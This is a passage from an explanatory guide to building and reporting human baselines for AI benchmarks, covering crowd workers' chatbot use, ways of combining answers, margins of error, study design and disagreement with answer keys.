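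*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a larger study of 928 Prolific participants, found a similar rate on that platform. Between May and July 2025, about 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, judging by their keystrokes, despite the researchers' steps to deter this. Some may have copied from another person or a website rather than a chatbot.

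Self-reports suggest that occasional use is more common. In a survey of Prolific users described by Stanford's business school, about two-thirds said they had never used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. A single study could still find a rate of 8% or 9%, because people who sometimes use AI don't use it every time.

Chatbots that complete whole studies on their own seem to be rarer. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure, so many of the flagged answers probably came from older, simpler bots.

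Another problem with Mechanical Turk is that one person may run several accounts. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show? (2025)* examined two studies on the platform and concluded that 33% to 56.4% of the accounts were probably run this way. If one person answers a question from five accounts, the answers aren't independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the question has a clear answer.

### How AI help changes a human baseline

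When participants submit a model's answers, the human baseline moves towards the model's score, which tends to hide differences between people and models. Suppose people score 65% on a benchmark without help and a model scores 95%. If 9% of participants submit the model's answers, the baseline rises to about 68%. If 84% do, it rises to 90% and mostly measures the model. On a benchmark where people score 90% and the model 40%, the same shares would lower the baseline to about 86% and 48%.

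If participants get help from an AI model, a task can appear solvable by people when only the model can match the answer key. Such help can also make difficult questions look easy when the participants are meant to lack expertise, as GPQA's non-experts were.

People who use AI may not copy its answers to every question. In the study of 928 participants, those flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which would put the average flagged participant ahead of about 93% of the others if scores followed a normal distribution. But Xu and Malkin found that flagged participants did worse on a multiple-choice question that checked their understanding of the survey. Only 67.4% got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though three leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly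 through the rest.

Most of the research concerns written answers, but most language-understanding benchmarks are multiple choice, so it is uncertain how often people use AI on benchmark questions. A low human score can offer some reassurance. If people average 69% on a task and the chatbots available to them score above 90%, most people can't have been copying the chatbots' answers.

### Detection and supervision

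Researchers are often unsure how to recognise AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed AI use, and the signs they cited most often were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast completion. But speed may be a poor clue. In Xu and Malkin's study, flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

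Copying and pasting is a better clue that someone used AI. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who either copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, or pasted something into every written answer. They also found that odd questions could help. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of flagged participants answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". These signs aren't proof, because Xu and Malkin had no independent way of knowing who had used AI.

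These methods work less well on multiple-choice tests. Someone can photograph the question with a phone, get an answer from a chatbot and click that option, which leaves no pasted text or writing style to examine.

Efforts to stop crowd workers from using AI have mixed results. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), an estimated 27.6% of Prolific workers used AI to write summaries when nothing discouraged them. This fell to about 16% when workers were directly asked not to use AI and either couldn't copy and paste or were shown the text as an image. But the request seemed to reduce quality, as the summaries that people wrote themselves kept fewer of the important keywords.

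On Prolific in 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it. They flagged four of 50 in the ordinary survey, but a difference this small could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copy and paste, and at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI. Poor answers replaced some of the pasted text, with 29.4% of responses irrelevant or just something like "yes" or "no".

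The most dependable way to get unaided answers is to watch people take the test, either in person or over video with their screens visible. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend considering laboratory or supervised online studies when unaided answers are essential. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, likewise rates supervised studies and studies that verify participants' identity as having a lower risk of AI contamination than text-heavy online tasks.

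Supervised testing costs more than online testing, so designers will usually test fewer people, and those who can come to a university on a weekday may be younger and better educated than the public. This matters little for a claim about specialists, because there are few of them anyway and their time is already expensive. To support a claim about most adults, designers could run a large online test and give the same questions to a smaller supervised group. If the two groups are otherwise similar and score about the same, AI help probably had little effect on the online group's average.

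### What to report

Declerck and colleagues recommend documenting people as carefully as researchers document their models. Their recommendations, and the problems above, suggest that a report should state:

- **Who took part:** how many people, their languages, education and relevant expertise, and how the researchers verified these.
- **How they were recruited:** the platform or institution, any filters, and how many people failed a qualifying test, dropped out or had their answers removed.
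- **How they were trained:** the full instructions, the practice items and any feedback.
- **What they were paid:** the hourly rate, based on the time people really took, and the rules for any bonus.
- **What they saw and could use:** the items, texts, tools and time limits, how these differed from the models' conditions, and what the researchers did to prevent or detect AI use.
- **Their individual answers:** each person's answer to each item, without names or other identifying details.

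*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to justify summarising human performance differently from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

Benchmark papers often leave out participants' individual answers. With these, other researchers can check whether a few careless people lowered the average, or recalculate the score without a questionable filter. Hartmann published every participant's answers in the pronoun study, so anyone who doubts the 78.5% average of the better-scoring half can calculate a different one.

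## How many people and questions are needed, and how are the answers combined?

One set of answers can produce several human baselines. Suppose five people answer the same 100 questions. Researchers can average the five scores, take a majority vote on each question, report the best person's score, or count every question that at least one person got right. These four results can differ widely because they measure different things.

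| Score | What it answers | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | How well does a typical member of this group do alone? | A few careless people lower it |
| Majority vote | How often does the group's most common answer match the key? | It depends on the number of voters |
| Best person | How well can anyone in this group do? | The winner is usually lucky as well as able |
| Pooled group | How many questions can at least one member solve? | It rises with every extra attempt, including guesses |

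Showing that a model does better than a typical person requires the average human score. The pooled score comes closer to showing that each question is solvable, but only if nobody can answer correctly by luck.

The best person's score also needs careful interpretation because it partly reflects luck. If twenty people each answer 50 questions, with an 80% chance of getting each one right, the highest score will average about 90%.

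### What a vote adds

On a two-choice question, a group of five gets the right answer by majority vote if three, four or all five of its members are right. If each member is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

There are ten ways to pick which three of the five people are right and five ways to pick which four are. If each person is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, the same sum gives 31.7%, so voting lowers the score.

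The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, and two more people join a group whose decision depends on a single vote. They correct a wrong decision if that vote is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*², and they overturn a right one if that vote is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The correction is more likely whenever *p* is above one half.

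| Each person's accuracy | Three voters | Five voters | Eleven voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |

Real groups usually gain less than this because people make the same mistakes. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 80 of 100 questions and a 40% chance on the other 20, which are misleading. Each person still averages 80%, but a majority vote of five gets 99.1% of the first set and 31.7% of the second right, or 85.7% overall. The gain from voting shrinks from about 14 points to about 6. If everyone misses exactly the same 20 questions, voting adds nothing.

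With more than two options, the accuracy of the combined answer depends on how the wrong votes are split. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of being right on a four-choice question. If the wrong votes spread evenly over the other three options, five voters will choose the right answer about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. If all the wrong votes go to one tempting option, the figure is again 31.7%.

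SuperGLUE mixes two kinds of human score. Tedeschi and colleagues point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that most of its human scores are for answers chosen by vote, but the 80.0 on WiC, a task about word senses, is the average of individual scores between 79% and 82%. Voting would probably have given a higher human score on WiC, so DeBERTa, which scored 77.5, may have been further behind a group of people than it looked.

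### SQuAD's human scores

In SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, each answer is a phrase from a paragraph of the article. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected answers from at least three people for each test question. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and the others as the correct answers, and the attempt exactly matched one of the others on 77.0% of the questions.

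Most mismatches were about where the phrase should begin or end. One person might mark "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". SQuAD's other metric, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It ignores "the", so the shorter answer has two words and the longer one has four. If the longer answer is the reference, the shorter one has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, but an exact-match score of 0. The average human F1 was 86.8%.

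This method put people at a disadvantage in two ways. It used a single person's answer, including any careless mistakes. It also gave that person fewer answers to match, because a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any recorded answer, while the person's own answer had to be removed from the list before scoring.

*NewsQA* (2016) reports two human F1 scores for SQuAD, 90.5 by the original method and 80.7 by its own. The best published model at the time scored 77.8, about 13 points below people by the first method and about three by the second.

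In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) switched from a single person's answers to a vote for SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the most common one. To break ties, they preferred giving an answer over marking the question unanswerable, and shorter answers over longer ones. They wrote that the earlier method had probably underestimated human performance.

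| | Method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | One person's answer | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Majority vote | 86.9 | 89.5 |

The difference between the two rows does not measure the effect of voting, because the datasets also differ in other ways. SQuAD 2.0 has different questions, about half of them unanswerable, and its designers asked workers to spend a minute on each question instead of 24 seconds. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, models passed the human F1 on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018 and on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019. The human score they passed in 2018 came from individual workers answering quickly, while the 2019 one combined the votes of a few workers who had more time.

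### Joining up people's answers is not voting

SloPragEval is a set of 300 five-choice questions in Slovene about what a speaker means. In one, a woman who spent her holiday in a forest cabin says only that "it was so green", and the right answer is that the holiday didn't impress her. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, sent each of 79 volunteers 50 random questions, and 57 replied. Every question got at least six answers.

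The volunteers averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Brglez and Vintar then joined different people's answers into six complete sets, which averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each set contains only one person's answer to each question, so these are not group scores. Joining the answers does not correct anyone's mistakes, so the average hardly moved. The spread shrank largely because each set covers more questions and mixes several people.

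GPT-5 scored 81% when prompted in Slovene and 82% in English. Brglez and Vintar describe these scores as practically on par with people, which is a fair comparison with the average volunteer. Combining the six answers by vote might have put people further ahead, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate by how much. On the hardest type of question, where the speaker is deliberately obscure or long-winded, volunteers averaged 68%. Voting would help on these questions only if the volunteers' mistakes were spread across the wrong options.

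### Eight teams and one model

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, held in March 2025, shows that how results are summarized can decide who wins. About forty strong students and specialists formed eight teams and had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. They could search the web and write code but not use generative AI. Epoch AI compared them with o4-mini-medium, then the best model on the benchmark.

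| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% (5 of 23) |
| Best team | 26% (6 of 23) |
| All teams pooled | 35% (8 of 23) |

The model solved more problems than the average team, one fewer than the best team, and three fewer than the pooled teams. It solved no problem that all the teams had missed.

Epoch AI considers the 19% a little low as a human baseline because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields. The 35% is probably too high because people got eight attempts and the model got one. If every team had a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of the eight would solve it 57% of the time. Giving the model eight attempts would make the pooled comparison fairer.

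The contest scores can't be applied directly to the full FrontierMath benchmark, because the hardest of three difficulty levels supplied 70% of the contest's problems but only 40% of the benchmark's. Weighting each level by its share of the benchmark raises the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled teams' score to 52%. But the same weighting gives the model a score of 37%, well above the 19% it got on the full benchmark. The contest's easier problems were probably easier than usual for their level. If so, the adjusted human scores are also too high.

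### Margins of error

If researchers wrote a new set of questions of the same kind, the same people would score a little differently. The standard error estimates the size of this variation. For accuracy *a* on *n* independent questions, with one scored answer to each, it is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. Over many repeated tests, the true accuracy should fall within this margin of the measured score about 95% of the time.

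| Accuracy | 100 questions | 200 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±6.9 | ±4.4 | ±3.1 |
| 70% | ±9.0 | ±6.4 | ±4.0 | ±2.8 |
| 90% | ±5.9 | ±4.2 | ±2.6 | ±1.9 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. SuperGLUE tested people on 100 questions per task, so the human score of 89.0 on BoolQ has a margin of error of about 6 points. DeBERTa's 1.4-point lead over the human score on that task is well within that margin.

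The simple formula breaks down for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. People got all 100 of their COPA questions right, which gives a margin of zero, as if no further question could ever catch them out. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs between

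$$\frac{a+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. For 100 right answers out of 100, it runs from 96.3% to 100%. DeBERTa's 98.4 on COPA falls inside that range, so the perfect human score is not good evidence that people were better. For the 5 problems out of 23 that o4-mini-medium solved, the interval runs from about 10% to 42%. The contest could not have separated a model at 22% from teams at 19%.

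These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but reading benchmarks often have many questions about one passage. A reader who misunderstands the passage may miss several of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error for a model on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. QuALITY, with about 20 questions on each text, needs the same correction.

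### Many answers from one person

A thousand answers from twenty people are worth less than a thousand answers from a thousand people. If one of the twenty is unusually good or careless, that affects fifty answers at once. Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)r$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results on different questions. If *r* is 0, people do not differ in ability and every answer counts in full. If *r* is 1, each person gets everything right or everything wrong, so a second answer from the same person adds no information. Dividing the total number of answers by *D* gives the effective number of answers, which replaces *n* in the formula for the standard error.

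If 20 people give 50 answers each and *r* = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 290 independent ones. If 100 people give 10 answers each, the design effect is 1.45 and the 1,000 answers are worth about 690 independent ones.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but these are for students taught in the same group, not for answers from one person. For a benchmark, researchers can estimate *r* from the spread of individual scores. In SloPragEval, where each person answered 50 questions, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. The actual standard deviation was 6, so the design effect is about (6/5.2)² = 1.3 and *r* is below 0.01. Those volunteers seem to have been similar in ability. A group that mixes careful and careless crowd workers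 would have a much higher *r*.

Ignoring these links can make a study look far more precise than it is. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used people's ratings of toxic comments to simulate comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. When the simulation treated each rating as independent, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When it kept each batch of comments together with the people who had rated it, 2,500 were needed.

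### More people or more questions?

With a budget for 1,000 answers, researchers could collect one answer to each of 1,000 questions or ten answers to each of 100. The first plan usually gives a better estimate of average accuracy. Miller considers a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. Even unlimited answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller was considering repeated answers from a model, but the arithmetic is the same for answers from different people.

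Taking a vote, or checking that each question is solvable, requires several people to answer each question, but the benefit of each extra person soon falls. In *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of image labelling, agreement scores rose steeply over the first few people and levelled off after roughly six to eight. This is only a rough guide for text.

Tasks without a single right answer can need many more people. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons between models more repeatable. It aimed to capture how people's responses vary, so it needed more than a few answers per item, which can't show whether opinion is split 60–40 or 80–20. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that favours the opposite approach for other goals: under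 certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on relabelling old ones.

### Testing a score against chance

To find out whether people did better than guessing, researchers can compare the score with the range that guessers would produce. With chance level *c* and *n* independent answers, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{a-c}{\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}}$$

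The standard error uses *c* instead of *a* because the test measures how likely the score would be if everyone were guessing. A score of 34% on 100 four-choice questions gives *z* = 0.09/0.0433 = 2.1. The exact probability of scoring at least 34% by blind guessing is about 3%, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. If several people gave many answers each, *n* should be the effective number of answers.

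Passing this test proves very little. With 10,000 independent answers, even 26% would be significantly above chance, although the people would know almost nothing.

### Comparing people and models on the same questions

When people and a model answer different questions, one side may get harder ones by chance, as in the pronoun study. Giving both the same questions removes this problem and usually narrows the margin of error on the difference between their scores.

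Suppose people's majority vote gets 180 of 200 questions right (90%) and a model gets 168 right (84%). If these were different sets of 200 questions, the margin on the 6-point difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{200}+\frac{0.84\times0.16}{200}}=6.6\text{ points}$$

The model might therefore be just as good as people. Now suppose both answered the same 200 questions, with these results:

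| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 162 | 18 |
| People wrong | 6 | 14 |

Only the 24 questions on which one side was right and the other wrong can tell them apart. If *b* is the number that only people got right and *d* the number that only the model got right, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+d-\frac{(b-d)^2}{n}}$$

Here it is 2.4 points, so the margin of error falls to 4.7. The difference is now between about 1 and 11 points, which is good evidence that people are ahead on questions of this kind. SuperGLUE's organisers could make the same comparison by rescoring each model on the questions that people answered.

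Designers can also work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. To detect a true difference *δ* four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is roughly

$$n=\frac{7.84\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single question. Miller uses *v* = 1/9 as a plausible value and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. In the example above, *v* is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.116, so a test of 300 questions could reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 points.

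### A worked study

Suppose designers have written 300 four-choice questions about what clauses in apartment leases imply. They want to claim that housing lawyers can answer them correctly but most adults can't. All the numbers that follow are invented.

In the pilot, five crowd workers and three lawyers answer 30 questions that are not in the main test and do not count towards the final scores. The workers average 45% and take two minutes per question, while the lawyers average 85% and take four. Two workers answered from their own experience of renting instead of from the lease, so the designers rewrite the instructions.

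**The sample size.** The designers want a margin of no more than 5 points for each group's average. Answers are linked in two ways here, because each person answers many questions and several people answer each question. With *k* answers per question and a correlation *q* between different people's results on the same question, the design effect becomes

$$D=1+(m-1)r+(k-1)q$$

The pilot is too small to estimate the correlations well, so the designers choose fairly cautious values of *r* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.2.

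| | Crowd workers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 20 |
| Answers per person | 30 | 45 |
| Answers per question | 5 | 3 |
| Total answers | 1,500 | 900 |
| Design effect | 3.25 | 3.6 |
| Effective answers | 462 | 250 |
| Expected margin | ±4.5 points | ±4.4 points |
| Working time | 50 hours | 60 hours |
| Hourly pay | $15 | $100 |
| Cost | $750 | $6,000 |

Twelve lawyers could supply the same 900 answers at the same price by doing 75 questions each, but the design effect would rise to 5.1 and the margin of error to 5.3 points, which is above the target.

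The pilot takes five hours of crowd work and six hours of lawyers' time, which adds $675. This brings the total cost to $7,425, not counting platform fees or the designers' time. Lawyers' pay makes up nearly 90% of that, so cutting the crowd group would save little.

The designers write down the decision rules before the main test so that they aren't tempted to choose thresholds that fit the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for researchers to state which analyses they planned in advance and how they decided when to stop collecting data. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) likewise recommends writing an analysis plan and calculating the sample size first, and predicts that most human evaluations will need more people and items than usual.

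| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Solvable by lawyers | The lawyers' whole 95% interval is above 75%, and at least two of the three lawyers match the key on at least 80% of the questions |
| Hard for most adults | The crowd's whole interval is below 60%, and the whole interval for the gap between the groups is above 20 points |
| Inconclusive | An interval includes its threshold |

The claim fails if a whole interval falls on the wrong side of its threshold, or if too few questions pass the two-of-three check. The check looks at individual questions because an average of 75% is weak evidence by itself. Up to a third of the questions could be unanswerable with that average, according to the formula used for QuALITY.

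The designers also check whether the study is likely to give a conclusive result. If lawyers' true average is 85%, their interval will almost certainly lie entirely above 75%, but if their true average is 80%, the chance of this is only about one in two. Designers who expect 80% would need to recruit more lawyers or accept that the study may be inconclusive.

The lawyers average 84% (interval about 79% to 89%), and at least two of three lawyers match the answer key on 267 questions, or 89%. The crowd workers average 47% (interval about 42% to 52%), so the gap is 37 points, give or take about 6. The questions count as solvable by lawyers and, provided that the crowd workers resemble the adult population, as hard for most adults.

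If the lawyers had averaged 78%, their interval would have run from about 73% to 83%, and the result would have been inconclusive. Testing more lawyers could settle it, but the plan should specify in advance how many to add and when to stop. Researchers who keep adding people until the interval is entirely above 75% will sometimes get that result by chance.

On 33 questions, at most one lawyer matched the answer key, and on seven of these none did. The designers send all 33 for review but still count them in the reported score of 84%, because dropping questions the lawyers missed would inflate their score.

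## What if people disagree with the answer key or with one another?

On 33 of the 300 questions in the lease study, at most one of the three lawyers matched the answer key. The scores alone can't show whether the key or the lawyers were wrong. A mismatch like this usually has one of five causes, and each needs its own remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A lawyer reads "landlord" as "tenant" | Leave the question as it is |
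| Missing knowledge | A lawyer has never dealt with subletting | Leave the question as it is, or test a specialist |
| Unclear instructions | A lawyer applies local law when the designers meant only the lease | Rewrite the instructions and test again |
| A wrong key | The question's writer misread the clause | Correct the key |
| More than one defensible answer | "Reasonable notice" could mean a week or a month | Reword the question, accept both answers or record how people split |

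All five lower the human baseline, but only wrong answer keys and questions with several defensible answers lower the noise ceiling, because even a perfect reader with clear instructions would lose marks on them.

Some SuperGLUE questions have a keyed answer that seems wrong, and others have more than one defensible answer. Declerck and colleagues found a BoolQ passage that describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the keyed answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes". Another passage explains that some people use "dove" and "pigeon" interchangeably, while scientists tend to use "dove" for the smaller species. The keyed answer to whether there is a difference is "no", but a careful reader could defend either answer.

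### Finding the cause

The easiest check is to ask the same people again a few days later. Those who slipped will usually correct their answers, while those who lack the knowledge will not. Asking new people helps identify the other causes. If the key is wrong, most of them will probably agree on a different answer. If the question has two defensible answers, they will split in roughly the same way as the first group.

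Declerck and colleagues describe a test of this kind in which 25 attendees at a 2022 conference in Copenhagen answered six questions from WiC, SuperGLUE's word-sense task. One pair was "A mother's love is not easily shaken" and "The theater was her first love." The key lists the senses of "love" as different, and 16 people agreed while nine did not. If the question were clear and each person had a 5% chance of making a mistake, nine or more of the 25 would get it wrong about twice in a million tries. On another question, about a dead phone line and "a dedicated line", only 11 of the 25 matched the key. Six questions are too few to show how common such splits are, but the results show that WiC's key sometimes depends on fine distinctions that readers don't share.

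People's explanations can show why they disagree with the key or with one another. A lawyer who writes "state law requires 30 days" has misunderstood the instructions, and one who quotes a clause that the question's writer overlooked has probably found an error in the key. Explaining answers can also help question writers catch their own mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions whose contributors had to write out full solutions. In several cases, this exposed a mistake and the contributor corrected the answer.

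If the cause is still uncertain, experts have to decide. They should choose their own answer before seeing the key, because it is easy to find reasons for an answer already marked as correct.

Experts' time is expensive, so designers often use models' answers to choose which questions experts should recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave models statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions and rechecked every question that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other rechecked questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question that the models could not see. When most models fail a question, that is a good reason to check the key, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

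Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use a more sensitive signal. They start from the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing, which gives the chance that test-taker *i* answers question *j* correctly as

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-z_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. Under this model, stronger test-takers always have a better chance than weaker ones. If the models with the highest total scores do worse on a question than the others, something may be wrong with its wording, key or marking. Truong and colleagues applied this idea to nine benchmarks, including MMLU, whose roughly 14,000 test questions would cost too much to review by hand. On the benchmark where the method worked best, reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of the questions it flagged.

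The method can also flag sound questions that test an unusual skill, since a model that is strong overall may be weak at that skill. It can miss a wrong answer key if the strongest models make the same mistake as the question writer.

### Disagreement that persists

The usual definition of textual entailment assumes that readers mostly infer the same thing from a text. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this assumption on 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers rated each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

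If people agree on an answer and differ only through random error, their ratings should form a single hump around it. If they read the sentences in two ways, the ratings should form two humps, and both should reappear when other people rate the same pair of sentences. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted single-hump and multi-hump curves to some of the ratings, then checked how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back.

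For most pairs, the ratings had a single peak, so readers largely agreed. But 20% of pairs had a second peak containing more than a fifth of the ratings, and the extra peaks generally helped predict held-out ratings. In one such pair, readers disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Workers earned 1.5 cents per rating, so some were probably careless, but random clicking would spread the ratings out rather than produce the same second peak in a new sample.

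One experiment found no evidence that more context settles these disagreements. People saw pairs of words, then the same words in sentences, then a whole paragraph from Wikipedia, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Tiredness may explain some of the increase, because paragraphs take more effort to read.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements for each of 4,645 items. For the 3,113 items from SNLI and MultiNLI, the researchers chose only those on which exactly three of the original five labels had agreed. They screened workers with an entry test of five easy items, which about 40% failed, and made one in ten of the later items a hidden check, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

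These two SNLI items, shortened here, had the same 3–2 vote originally:

| Text | Statement | Original five labels | New hundred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman wearing headphones sits on a bench | She is listening to music | 3 true, 2 open | 7 true, 93 open |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 true, 2 open | 50 true, 50 open |

The original key lists both statements as true. The headphones label was a chance result of asking only five people, and the key should change. More votes can't produce a right answer for the parachute statement, because readers really do disagree about it.

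Among the most disputed items, the new majority differed from the old key on 25% in SNLI and 32% in MultiNLI. These changes amount to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, though rechecking the less disputed items might have added a few more.

Nie and colleagues then had another 100 people judge 200 items from each set. On the MultiNLI items, this second panel's majority matched the first panel's majority 86% of the time, but matched the old key only 66% of the time. Where opinion is nearly evenly split, the "right" answer depends partly on who took part, even with 100 people voting.

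### Scoring models against the spread

If 60 of 100 people judge that a statement follows from a text and 40 judge that it doesn't, a key with only one answer records that it follows. Suppose one model gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives 100% and 0%. Both models are right according to the key. To tell them apart, researchers can add up the absolute differences between a model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each answer. This sum, called the Manhattan distance, is 0 for the first model and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for the second.

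Nie and colleagues used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *p* is the share of people who chose each answer, *q* is the model's probability and *m* is the average of the two, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

A distance of 0 means the model's probabilities match the human shares exactly. The second panel also provides a human baseline for this score.

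| | SNLI items | MultiNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| Second panel of people | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Best model of 2020 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MultiNLI items, the best model matched the spread of people's answers no better than a program that gives every answer the same probability. Accuracy was also a poor guide to this ability, since the model that came closest to the spread on those items had the second-lowest accuracy of the nine tested.

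Some researchers now use only scores of this kind. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that the third Learning with Disagreements competition stopped scoring systems against a single label. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains that systems had to predict how a group's answers would be spread and how a particular person would label an item, given some of that person's earlier labels. One dataset used pairs of Quora questions, like GLUE's QQP, but people rated how close in meaning they were on a scale from −5 to 5, so they didn't have to apply a yes-or-no definition of "duplicate".

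Results are mixed on how well language models predict individual people's labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, report that a model shown suitable examples can predict them effectively. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that models predicted them poorly and, when asked for a spread of labels, tended to fall back on stock answers such as 90–10 or 80–20. The two studies prompted models differently, which may partly explain the mixed results.

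In 120 set-ups, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two ways to obtain a model's spread of answers. Models came closer to the human spread when they stated percentages directly than when researchers asked the same question repeatedly and counted the answers, but counting was better at finding the majority's answer. A model that scores well against a single key may therefore still poorly predict how much people disagree.

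Human disagreement also helps explain apparent mistakes by models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders. In the studies where people were most consistent, it found that average agreement with a held-out coder was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided the other coders. When a model disagrees with one person's label on an ambiguous text, another person might well have disagreed too.

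### One answer or several?

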